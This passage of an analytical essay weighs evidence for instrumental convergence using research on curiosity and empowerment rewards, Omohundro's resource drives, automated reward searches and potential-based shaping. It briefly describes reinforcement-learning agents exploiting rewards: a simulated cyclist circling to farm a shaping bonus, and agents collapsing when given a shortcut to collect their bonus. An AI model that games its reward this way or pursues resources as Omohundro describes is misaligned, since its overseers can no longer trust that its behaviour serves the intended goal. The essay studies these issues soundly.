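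The Hertfordshire group later named more forerunners in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014). They mention the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's maxim that one should act to increase the number of choices, and Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the harm people suffer when their actions seem to have no effect. They add that physicists had recently proposed a very similar principle based on thermodynamics. That may be the most independent rediscovery, since it did not start from the study of animals or people.

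A fair count might treat Schmidhuber and Klyubin's group as separate discoverers and Barto's group as borrowers. Two independent discoveries would multiply the odds by 4 under the earlier assumptions, raising the probability from 20% to 50%. Even this count is generous, because Schmidhuber rewarded information while Klyubin's group rewarded control, so their discoveries support each other only through a broader claim that covers both. The count is nearer to one for the usefulness of control alone. Barto and Schmidhuber also disagree about how information and control are related. Barto thinks prediction is valuable only because it helps with control, as a weather forecast helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella, and he expects Schmidhuber to say the reverse.

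### Omohundro's route through rational choice

Omohundro owed very little to this tradition. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he takes his theory from the mathematics of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s and Leonard Savage later extended. He argues that any activity uses up some combination of space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and that a system that obtains more of them can usually do better at whatever it is trying to do.

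Exploration follows from this without appeal to curiosity. Omohundro reasons that a system gains from finding resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep competitors from reaching them first. A chess machine that plans far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to pursue space travel. He borrowed the word "drive" from psychology, but his argument doesn't depend on how people behave. He calls the rational agent of economics a poor model of human beings and expects it to fit AI much better.

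Omohundro's agreement with the engineers therefore doesn't come from copying, and the two lines of thought could be wrong for different reasons. For example, Harlow's monkey experiments can't reveal a mistake in the axioms of rational choice. But Omohundro's argument shouldn't be counted as a fourth discovery, because it is a deduction and supports its conclusion only as far as its premises are true of the machines people build. An observation that engineers found something useful doesn't depend on those premises.

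Evidence from different sources is not always worth more than the same amount of evidence from one. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that the claim that it is, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is known to fail in some models. One reason is that matching results from a single method can raise confidence in that method, while one result from each of several doubtful methods may leave all of them doubtful.

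### Unpublished failures and convenient tests

Copying weakens premise 3 less, which says that agents trained with these rewards learned useful behaviour. When a curiosity bonus works on a new task, that success is new evidence even if the bonus was copied from earlier work. The risk for this premise is that the successes people hear about are not a fair sample.

A researcher whose new bonus doesn't help has little to publish. Suppose that a new bonus has a 50% chance of beating the standard method on some test if the usefulness claim is true, and a 25% chance if it is false. If a team commits to one bonus in advance and it succeeds, the odds that the claim is true double. If a team instead tries six unrelated bonuses and publishes the best, its chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.5^6$, or 98%, if the claim is true, and $1 - 0.75^6$, or 82%, if it is false. The published success then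 multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Successes from three such teams, working in complete isolation, would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 30%, while one success from the team that committed in advance would raise it to 33%.

It is hard to know how often failures go unpublished, but some are published. Barto and Şimşek reported that their first reward added little, and Schmidhuber wrote in his 2010 overview that it is always possible to design environments where curiosity makes an agent do worse. His point is only that such environments are possible, so it doesn't contradict the usefulness claim, which is about most environments.

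The choice of tests introduces another bias. Burda and colleagues suspected that points and novelty overlap in Atari games, which would make commercial sense because a game that kept showing good players the same screen would have bored its customers. So a curiosity bonus could succeed in these games even if information were useless for most goals elsewhere. In effect, human curiosity shaped both the games and the bonuses, so success in the games is weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

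The early tests were even more convenient, because the inventors of the rewards built them. Barto and Şimşek's playroom contained objects designed to be harder or easier to operate, so earlier skills were bound to help with later ones. In his 1991 experiment, Schmidhuber scored the agent on the accuracy of its world model, which the reward also encouraged. The experiment showed that curiosity is a good way to get knowledge, but not whether that knowledge was useful. Schmidhuber reports that later experiments, up to 2002, also showed faster progress towards external goals.

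Finally, curiosity, competence and control are only some of the internal motives engineers have tried, and some of the others point the opposite way. Schmidhuber describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues whose agents act to make their surroundings more predictable. By Friston's own account, people tend to object that such an agent should retire to a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber also discusses a classification of intrinsic motives that includes a liking for stability. Premise 2 includes only the rewards that match Omohundro's list, which makes engineers' choices look more uniform than they are.

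### Natural selection as the first discoverer

An engineer who copies curiosity from animals is copying a trait that natural selection produced independently and that has survived a very long test. This is a good reply to the objection that engineers borrowed from animals.

The psychological evidence fits this account. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. A learned reward, such as a sound that an animal associates with food, loses its effect unless food keeps following it, but the opportunity to explore stays attractive without being followed by food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built these motives in, probably because exploration and play helped ancestors to reproduce. For example, they and Barto suggest that an animal that knows its surroundings finds food more efficiently and is more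 likely to escape a predator.

Borrowing from animals therefore passes on evolution's evidence, which may be stronger than the evidence from one engineer's success. If curiosity is ten times as likely to have evolved in a world where the usefulness claim is true, the fact that it evolved raises the claim's probability from 20% to 71%. But this evidence counts only once, so if a hundred engineers copy the same animals, the probability stays at 71% unless their machines add new evidence by passing new tests.

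The number of times curiosity evolved independently is also uncertain. Rats, monkeys and people are all mammals and may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Selection has had time to remove curiosity from any lineage where it did more harm than good, so its survival in each is some evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence than if it had evolved independently each time. Curiosity in octopuses would be better evidence, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago.

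Natural selection also judges traits by a single standard, success in leaving descendants, rather than by how well they serve a wide range of terminal goals. An animal's life does include many different tasks, so its curiosity is decent evidence that information helps with feeding, escaping and finding mates. Extending this to a machine whose goal is to prove theorems or corner the tin market requires a further argument that broad knowledge of its surroundings would help with those goals too.

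Natural selection tested animals' drives only in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and returned to attack it every day for a month. He says evolution pushes animals towards rational behaviour only in situations that occur, and the bird's ancestors had not encountered shiny bumpers. Salge and colleagues make the same point about intrinsic motives in general: selection favours a drive because it helps on average, and the drive can persist after changed circumstances make it harmful.

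The curiosity that evolved was also restrained. Singh and colleagues say that exploration aids survival "if deployed in the right way", and give suitably cautious exploration as an example. Berlyne thought that animals prefer moderate novelty and find too much unpleasant. This supports the claim that some information-seeking is useful, but not that more is always better. Many curiosity bonuses nevertheless reward information-seeking as if more were always better.

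All of this evidence bears on the usefulness claim, but it gives much less support to the pursuit claim because Hull's explanation of exploration failed. He had argued that animals learn to explore because it leads to food, which is close to saying that they seek information as an instrumental goal. The experiments showed that animals explore without having learned any such connection. Harlow's monkeys had a built-in motive to explore, much like an agent with a curiosity bonus, and had not worked out that understanding latches would help them reach some other goal.

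## What automated searches for reward functions find

Engineers who design a reward can copy their own curiosity. An automated search instead tries thousands of rewards and keeps whichever makes agents best at a task, so it is a cleaner test of whether information, competence and control help with most goals. If they do, automated searches should keep finding rewards for them. But people still choose which rewards the search can try and which tasks it uses to judge them.

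### How the two loops work

A search program runs two loops. The outer loop proposes a reward function, and in the inner loop a new agent learns from that reward for a whole lifetime and is scored on the task. The program repeats the inner loop in many environments and averages the scores before trying another reward. Some programs work through a list of rewards, while others imitate natural selection. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the second method, in which the program varies the existing candidates, scores the new versions and selects the next generation from old and new together.

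Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the search can choose from, $M$ is an environment drawn at random, and $h$ is the history of an agent learning from $r$ in $M$. $F$ is the agent's score on the task, which they call its fitness. If $F$ counts meals, a reward may pay the agent for all sorts of things, but only meals raise its score.

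The set $\mathcal{R}$ includes the task reward, so the optimal reward scores at least as well as the task reward on average. It is therefore not very surprising when a search beats the task reward. The behavior that the winning reward encourages is more interesting.

### Opening boxes before there is food

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put an agent in a small grid of four connected rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened one, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat in that step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals, and the search tested 54,000 reward functions.

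Their 2010 paper, written with Jonathan Sorg, lists the values of the best reward functions. In one condition, food was available throughout the agent's lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

| Agent's situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
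| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both rewards favour opening boxes, since they give a hungry agent more for a half-open box than for any other situation. When food came late, the advantage was only 0.04, but that was enough to guide the agent through the first half of its life because nothing else gave a higher reward. It ran back and forth opening empty boxes and could start eating as soon as food appeared, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contained food.

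The reward for opening boxes also helped when there was food from the start. Agents with the best reward ate from both boxes, while those rewarded only for eating mostly stayed beside one, waiting for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but often failed to stop and eat.

The reward covers one specific action that leads to food in every environment the search used, although the resulting behavior looks like play and Singh and colleagues describe it that way. In a companion experiment from 2009, the agent needed water because it could not eat while thirsty, but drinking itself added nothing to its fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best reward based only on eating included a penalty for being thirsty. The method that found a reward for handling boxes therefore also found one for drinking water, which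 is not a case of seeking information, competence or control.

Singh's group concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. Both exist because they help agents succeed, and they differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success. Sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is reproductive success itself. On this view, curiosity is one useful intermediate step among many, and a search will select it where finding things out helps the agent succeed. To support the usefulness claim, searches would have to keep selecting rewards for information across very different worlds, whereas they select rewards for water only in worlds where agents get thirsty.

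The boxes experiment couldn't test that because its rewards could depend only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, not on novelty, learning progress or empowerment. In a worm-hunting world, Singh's group did let the reward include a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently, and the search gave that bonus a large weight.

The agent's learning algorithm also affected which reward performed best. The algorithm started with value estimates close to zero for every action. The best eating-only reward gave the agent a small penalty for each hungry step, so the estimates for actions it had tried without success fell below zero, and below those for untried actions. The penalty was in effect a small exploration bonus. The search was partly compensating for slow learning, since Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple reward for eating would have led to the best behaviour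 given a long enough life, a stable environment and a suitable learning algorithm.

### Evolving rewards as programs

Testing every reward on a list becomes impractical when rewards can depend on many variables. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which treats each reward as a small program and breeds better ones over generations. In the food-and-water world, the evolved rewards beat the best one from Singh's list. Giving the programs the agent's position as well as its hunger and thirst improved the result slightly.

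Niekum then added two or four variables that were just random numbers. Progress slowed relatively little, apparently because the search soon stopped using them. This is evidence that such a search can separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones, at least in a small world. If every search produced a bonus for whatever its designers measured, we couldn't tell from the winning rewards what is useful.

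Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that searching for a reward might be particularly useful when the agent may face many different environments, when its environment changes, or when its life is short. In each case the agent has to learn a lot in little time. In a bibliography of the field, W. Langdon describes the improvement in their experiments as slight when the environment was static and larger when it changed or the agents' lives were short.

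### A search for curiosity programs

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched a much richer set of rewards. Their programs combined up to seven modules, such as neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance. Removing duplicates and programs that could not work left about 52,000 candidates. They tried 26,000, using earlier results to predict which to try next, and the search took 13 days of GPU time. Only about 0.5% of the programs clearly stood out.

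The best program needed just five modules. Alet and colleagues call it FAST, for Fast Action-Space Transition. A network $g$ learns to predict the agent's last action from the state it has just reached, and the reward is the difference between the network's predictions for two successive states:

$$i_t = \left\lVert g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_t) \right\rVert.$$

An agent therefore earns more by moving between places where it tends to act differently. FAST is hard to classify as a curiosity reward in the strict sense, because its formula does not measure novelty or information, and the reward does not necessarily fade once the agent knows its surroundings.

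Thirteen of the top sixteen programs were variants of FAST. The other three were variants of a more complicated program that predicts forwards and backwards between states. This program rewards the agent for prediction errors, which are larger in unfamiliar places, and for moving to a very different state. As far as Alet and colleagues know, nobody had proposed either design before. They suspect that FAST had seemed too simple to work and that the other design was too complicated for a person to invent.

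They then tested the best sixteen programs on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The table gives ranges of one standard deviation around the average task score.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random bonus | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published human designs | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

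The search found the programs in a grid world, but they matched the human designs, including random network distillation, in quite different worlds. They also did better than the human designs at swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum.

However, the search was a seriously flawed test of whether task success leads to curiosity. Its first phase scored programs only by how many different cells of an empty grid the agent visited, so the winners were bound to encourage exploration. Alet and colleagues also called what they were looking for a "curiosity module" and modelled its building blocks on human inventions. Their language could express random network distillation, but not rewards for counts, learning progress or diverse skills.

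The later tests are better evidence because they used task scores. Among the programs that explored the grid well, more than 90% also did well on the pendulum and on landing a simulated spacecraft, so exploring well was a good predictor of success at tasks that had nothing to do with visiting many places. But the comparison with constant and random bonuses was a weak test. Every agent, even one whose bonus was always zero, received its rewards through a formula that gave the task reward almost no weight at first, so the comparison included no agent trained on the ordinary task reward.

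That formula came from another search, over 2,500 ways of combining the bonus $i_t$ with the task reward $r_t$ in the spacecraft game:

$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\,i_t + (t/T)\,r_t}{1 + i_t},$$

where $t/T$ is the fraction of the agent's life that has passed. When there is no task reward, a bonus of 0.1 gives the agent 0.1 at the start of its life but only about 0.009 at the end. Alet and colleagues had allowed the combination to depend on the agent's age, and the search chose to phase curiosity out.

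### Curiosity that stops when it has done its job

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a clean test because its reward was a general-purpose neural network with no built-in preference for novelty. The network took in everything the agent had seen and received during its life, and the agent learned only from the network's output. The outer loop calculated how small changes to the network would alter the agent's learning, then adjusted the network to raise the total task reward over a lifetime.

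In a world called Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward alone or the task reward plus a count bonus. The count bonus and a prediction-error bonus hindered agents by continuing to encourage exploration after the goal had been found.

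Another world contained three objects whose values changed between lifetimes. A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and then keep returning to the better one, and discouraged them from ever going to B.

This matches the decision-theoretic value of information. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per choice. If it knew the values of A and C and chose the better one, it would average about 0.40. Learning exactly how bad B is would not raise its average, because B is never better than C. An ordinary curiosity bonus would still have rewarded the agent for learning this. So when the search could choose any pattern of exploration, it found a much more selective form of curiosity than engineers usually build.

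Zheng and colleagues designed these worlds so that exploring would help. They had predicted that a reward for seeking information would emerge if it was useful, and it did. This supports the idea that searches select curiosity where it helps, but it doesn't show how often curiosity helps in worlds designed for other purposes.

The experimenters also tested whether their reward worked for only one kind of learner. It still helped when they changed the agent's learning algorithm, reversed the effects of its moves, or added diagonal moves. But RL², which trains the agent's policy across many lifetimes instead of its reward, did better in the original worlds. Its agents had no curiosity bonus, so a special reward was unnecessary when training across lifetimes could improve the agent directly.

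### Recent searches and rewards written by language models

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, published the plan for a search before running it, which guards against reporting only the successes. Each candidate reward assigned values to four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The values could be negative, so a reward could discourage any of these events. Metoyer compared a guided search, which concentrated on variations of its best candidates, with one that drew candidates at random. The two searches took 1,560 training runs in total.

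The guided search selected a reward function with positive values for all four events. The agent earned reward for its first pickup, first drop and first opening or closing in each episode, and could keep earning reward for new views. Metoyer then tested this reward function on a new task, in which the agent had to find a key and use it to open a locked door.

| Reward on the new task | Average success rate during training | Agents that solved it |
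|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 6.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Best reward from random search | 29.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Best reward from guided search | 45.7% | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed reward for the key and locked door | 76.8% | 20 of 20 |

The guided search's reward for handling objects did far better than a bonus for novelty alone. But Metoyer points out that the tasks used in the search also involved keys and doors, so the result mostly shows that handling objects is useful in tasks that require it. On the search tasks, the guided search did not reliably beat random search. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices mattered, such as giving positive values to pickups and to opening things, and that about one random candidate in sixteen would get all of these choices right.

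A small change then made the selected reward harmful. Metoyer added an action that let the agent collect all its remaining bonus without doing anything else. On one of the original tasks, average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that other agents had achieved with the task reward alone. The search could not have selected against rewards vulnerable to this action, because nothing like it existed during the search. The usefulness claim is about most environments, and a reward that does best in a few may do badly in most others.

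Language models can now write the candidate rewards. Metoyer reports that rewards written this way in work by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues outperformed expert-written ones on most of the tasks. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to write reward code for robot navigation and revise it based on how each version performed. These searches are even less independent of human ideas. *EvoNav* starts from a simplified version of an existing human-designed reward, and language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing about curiosity. The models' instructions also describe the task, so a good result may show only that the model can identify useful steps towards one goal.

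### Whether any search found a control reward

None of these searches found empowerment or any other general measure of control. Most couldn't have, because their rewards depended on a few named events or variables. Even Alet and colleagues' language had no built-in operation for the maximisation in the empowerment formula.

The box-opening reward that the search selected and empowerment both involve control, but the first rewards using control to get food, while empowerment rewards keeping options open. Suppose an agent stands at a closed box in a corner, and its moves always work. It can stay, leave in two directions or open the box, so it has four possible outcomes and 2 bits of one-step empowerment. Once the box is fully open, only three outcomes remain and empowerment drops to 1.58 bits. In the middle of a room, away from both boxes, it would be 2.32 bits. An agent maximising one-step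 empowerment would therefore stand in the middle of a room and leave the boxes alone.

The learned reward closest to a general control reward came from a version of Zheng and colleagues' three-object world in which A, B and C were boxes. The agent needed a key to open any of them, and the key had no value of its own. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, whereas those trained on the learned reward fetched the key first. The key was useful in every lifetime, even though the best box varied. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, but the experimenters had made every goal depend on the same key.

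Natural selection is the one search that might have found a more general control reward. In *Empowerment*, Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. One reason they give is that a universal reward could keep working as an organism's body and senses changed. But Zheng and colleagues' learned reward, which was specific to one small world, also kept working when they changed the agent's available moves. So if a reward keeps working when the body changes, that is weak evidence that it measures control in general.

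## Subgoals a planner works out versus rewards a designer adds

Zheng and colleagues built a world of locked boxes in which agents fetched the key because their learned reward encouraged it. A planner that understood the boxes would have fetched the key without that reward. Someone watching the two agents couldn't tell them apart while the boxes were locked. If the boxes were open, the planner would leave the key, but an agent rewarded for holding keys would still pick it up.

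Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents like the planner, which works out subgoals for itself, but most of the engineering work is on agents that are rewarded directly for the behaviour in question. To support the thesis with this work, one therefore has to show not only that the reward helped but also that a planner would behave the same way without it.

### Buying plane tickets

The article *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, illustrates the difference between a subgoal and an added reward with a bad argument about air travel. The argument is that because nobody gets on a plane without a ticket, people on planes must enjoy buying tickets and will probably buy another if offered one. It fails because passengers buy tickets to get somewhere. They have no separate drive to buy them, and most would turn down a ticket to a city they had no reason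 to visit.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let $U$ score outcomes by the agent's goal, and let $X$ be a class of policies, such as those that gather information. To call $X$ instrumentally convergent is to claim that, for most goals,

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \pi\right] \in X.$$

The best policy falls inside $X$ even though $U$ may contain no term for $X$. An engineer who adds a curiosity bonus changes the goal from $U$ to $U + \beta B$, where $B$ is the total bonus. The agent then gathers information partly because information now counts towards its score.

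Chess shows how a subgoal that a planner works out can differ from a reward that a designer adds. As Arbital points out, a strong chess program usually protects its pawns, but it has no drive to protect them and will sacrifice one whenever that gives the best chance of checkmate. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, considers a designer who wants a program to win and also rewards it for capturing the opponent's queen, because wins alone provide very sparse feedback. Sorg describes this as specifying a subgoal, which is accurate from the designer's point of view, but the program now values the capture in itself. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0.5 for capturing the queen, the program will choose taking the queen with a 40% chance of winning (an expected reward of 0.9) over leaving it with an 80% chance (0.8).

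### Exploring without a bonus

Suppose an agent has two options at every step. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.6. The agent has never tried the other option, which gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. Trying it once will reveal which.

With one step left, the agent should play safe, since the untried option pays only 0.5 on average. With two steps left, it should try the other option first. Half the time it will find that the option pays 1, and collect 2 in total. The rest of the time it will get nothing, switch to the safe option and collect 0.6. The average is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for playing safe twice. With $n$ steps left, trying the other option first earns

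$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.6\,(n-1) = 0.8n - 0.3,$$

while playing safe throughout earns $0.6n$.

| Steps left | Always play safe | Try the other option first | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

The trial lowers expected reward by 0.1 on that step, but the information it provides raises expected reward by 0.2 on every later step. A planner that does this calculation explores without a bonus, and it stops after one try because it has nothing more to learn. Whether it explores also depends on the circumstances. If the safe option gave a reward of 0.9, the planner would explore only with more than nine steps left. If it already knew the other option's reward, it would have no reason to test it.

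An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the safe option's 0.6 with the unknown option's average of 0.5 and always chooses the safe one. A bonus above 0.1 for the first try makes it explore. But a fixed bonus is a crude substitute for the planner's calculation. With a bonus of 0.2, the agent will try the unknown option even on its last step, when the information is useless, and lose 0.1 on average. If the safe option gave 0.9, the same bonus would be too small to make the agent explore, however many steps remained.

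Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem if the agent ignores its own future learning. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes agents that choose the best long-run policy as if their current beliefs would never change. With ten steps left, such an agent would value always playing safe at 6.0 and always choosing the untried option at 5.0. It would overlook the plan worth 7.7, which depends on changing course if the untried option turns out badly.

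Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. Crawling to a nearby bush has a reward of -5. The bush has a 10% chance of providing meals worth 150 each, and otherwise has no food. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%, staying on the weed is worth 420 and moving to the bush for good is worth 280. A caterpillar that ignores what it would learn at the bush therefore stays on the weed. One that plans to return if the bush is empty can expect 600, so it makes the trip.

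Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning algorithms behave like the first caterpillar, and that curiosity rewards are popular because they make up for the value of information that these algorithms leave out. Sorg similarly proves that an agent that keeps track of its uncertainty but can't plan well enough to use it will explore efficiently if it receives a bonus proportional to the variance of its beliefs. In both cases the bonus helps because the agent fails to work out something that a better planner would.

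### Rewards that cancel

A designer can sometimes guide an agent without giving it anything new to pursue. One attempt went wrong in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simplified version. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forwards and one back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so enough trips back and forth earn more than reaching the goal.

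The remedy is to take the bonus back when the cyclist retreats. If a backward move incurs a penalty of 3, the round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising the state is, and rewards the change in potential as the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

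$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Over a path from $s_0$ to $s_N$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the agent runs forever, then the last potential's term, which is multiplied by $\gamma^N$, shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

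The same holds at every later state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, shaping changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so their ranking is unchanged.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward without this form can make an inferior policy score best in some environment, unless the addition just multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. A designer who knows nothing more about the environment therefore can't safely add any other kind of reward.

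In tasks that end after a set number of steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ no longer vanishes, so the agent can gain by finishing in a state with high potential. The usual fix, which Lidayan and colleagues use in some of their experiments, is to set the potential to zero at the final step.

### Shaping as a set of first guesses

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing what an agent initially expects. His proof is for Q-learning, where an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best option in the next state. The proof compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial estimates are higher by the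 potential $\Phi(s)$.

Suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no task reward. The first learner starts with estimates of zero and receives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$, so its estimate was 0.7 too low. The second starts with estimates of 2 and 3. The next state is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ after discounting, so its estimate of 2 was also 0.7 too low. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners make identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so their behaviour is indistinguishable under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions.

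A potential-based reward therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are promising. Someone who thinks the treasure is probably in the cellar will search there first, but they don't have a second goal of being in the cellar, and they will leave if they find no treasure.

Initial estimates can greatly affect how long an agent takes to learn. Wiewiora notes that when an agent must reach a goal, starting with estimates that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates keep that growth polynomial. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that even a simple shift of the potential function can make shaping more effective, although it leaves the designer's preferences between states unchanged.

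Klassen notes that the true value of each state would be an especially good potential. With it, the best action in any state earns an average of zero on the next step, counting both task and shaping reward, and every worse action earns less, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act perfectly. But the true values depend on the task. If the same potential helped agents on many unrelated tasks, that would be evidence that some states are valuable for many goals, which is close to the usefulness claim and to what Turner's POWER measures by averaging over goals.

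### Curiosity and control rewards that don't cancel

If we ignore discounting, a potential-based reward adds up to zero over any loop that returns the agent to the same state. Count bonuses and empowerment don't cancel this way. A count bonus is positive on every visit, however small it becomes, and an agent that stands still in the middle of Klyubin and colleagues' grid receives 2.32 bits of empowerment at every step. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that count bonuses, prediction error, random network distillation and empowerment can all change which policies are best. A bonus that fades to zero can do this only while it lasts.

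Forbes and colleagues tested the problem in a small grid world where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent received a task reward only for reaching the goal. It also received a count bonus for visiting new positions, and the count restarted in every episode, so the bonus never faded permanently. They also built a version of the bonus that cancels out over each episode. In its simplest form, this version gives the agent the bonus as usual until the last step, then deducts the whole discounted total. A second form first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction is zero on average. The table shows the results for the strongest bonus they tried.

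| Reward during training | Training steps until reliable success | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Never | 635 steps |
| Count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 steps |
| Count bonus, repaid at the end | Never | 635 steps |
| Count bonus minus its average, repaid at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 steps |

The ordinary count bonus made the task learnable, but the agent learned a route about eleven steps longer than the one it learned when the bonus cancelled. With a much weaker bonus and a different discount factor, agents with the ordinary bonus learned fastest, and their final episodes were only slightly longer, at 37.3 steps against 35.9 for agents that had only the task reward. The failure in the third row shows that an agent may not find the best policy even when the bonus leaves that policy unchanged. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the large deduction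 at the end misled the agent into treating the places it reached late in an episode as bad.

Repayment also works only if the agent is slow to notice it. Forbes and colleagues explain that the delay keeps the agent from discovering early that the bonus is worthless in the long run. A planner that knew the rule would ignore the bonus from the start.

Information gain comes closer to the required form than most curiosity rewards. Lidayan and colleagues extend the shaping theorem by treating everything the agent has observed as part of its state. If the potential is the agent's certainty about how the world works, and rewards aren't discounted, the reward for becoming more certain is the agent's information gain. They prove that adding rewards based on potentials of this kind doesn't change which way of learning is best, again with the correction for tasks that end.

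The two-option example shows why that correction matters. Let the potential be 0.2 once the agent knows the second option's reward, and zero before that and at the end.

- With one step left, the agent earns and repays the 0.2 on the same step. It compares 0.5 with 0.6 and plays safe.
- With two steps left, it doesn't repay the 0.2 until the second step. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 0.7 with 0.6 and explores.

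This agent makes the same choice as the planner in both cases. The ordinary bonus of 0.2, which is never subtracted later, leads it to explore in both.

Empowerment is harder to convert. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that their guarantee doesn't cover most empowerment rewards, because these depend partly on actions the agent has yet to take. A designer who can calculate empowerment for each state could use it as the potential, and so reward increases in control rather than control itself. In the earlier example of a charger in the corner, an agent with the full empowerment bonus never settled there. With empowerment as the potential, and ignoring discounting, it would lose 0.74 once on the way into the corner and then collect 0.5 at every step. The agent would still be rewarded for moving into open space, but not for staying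 there.

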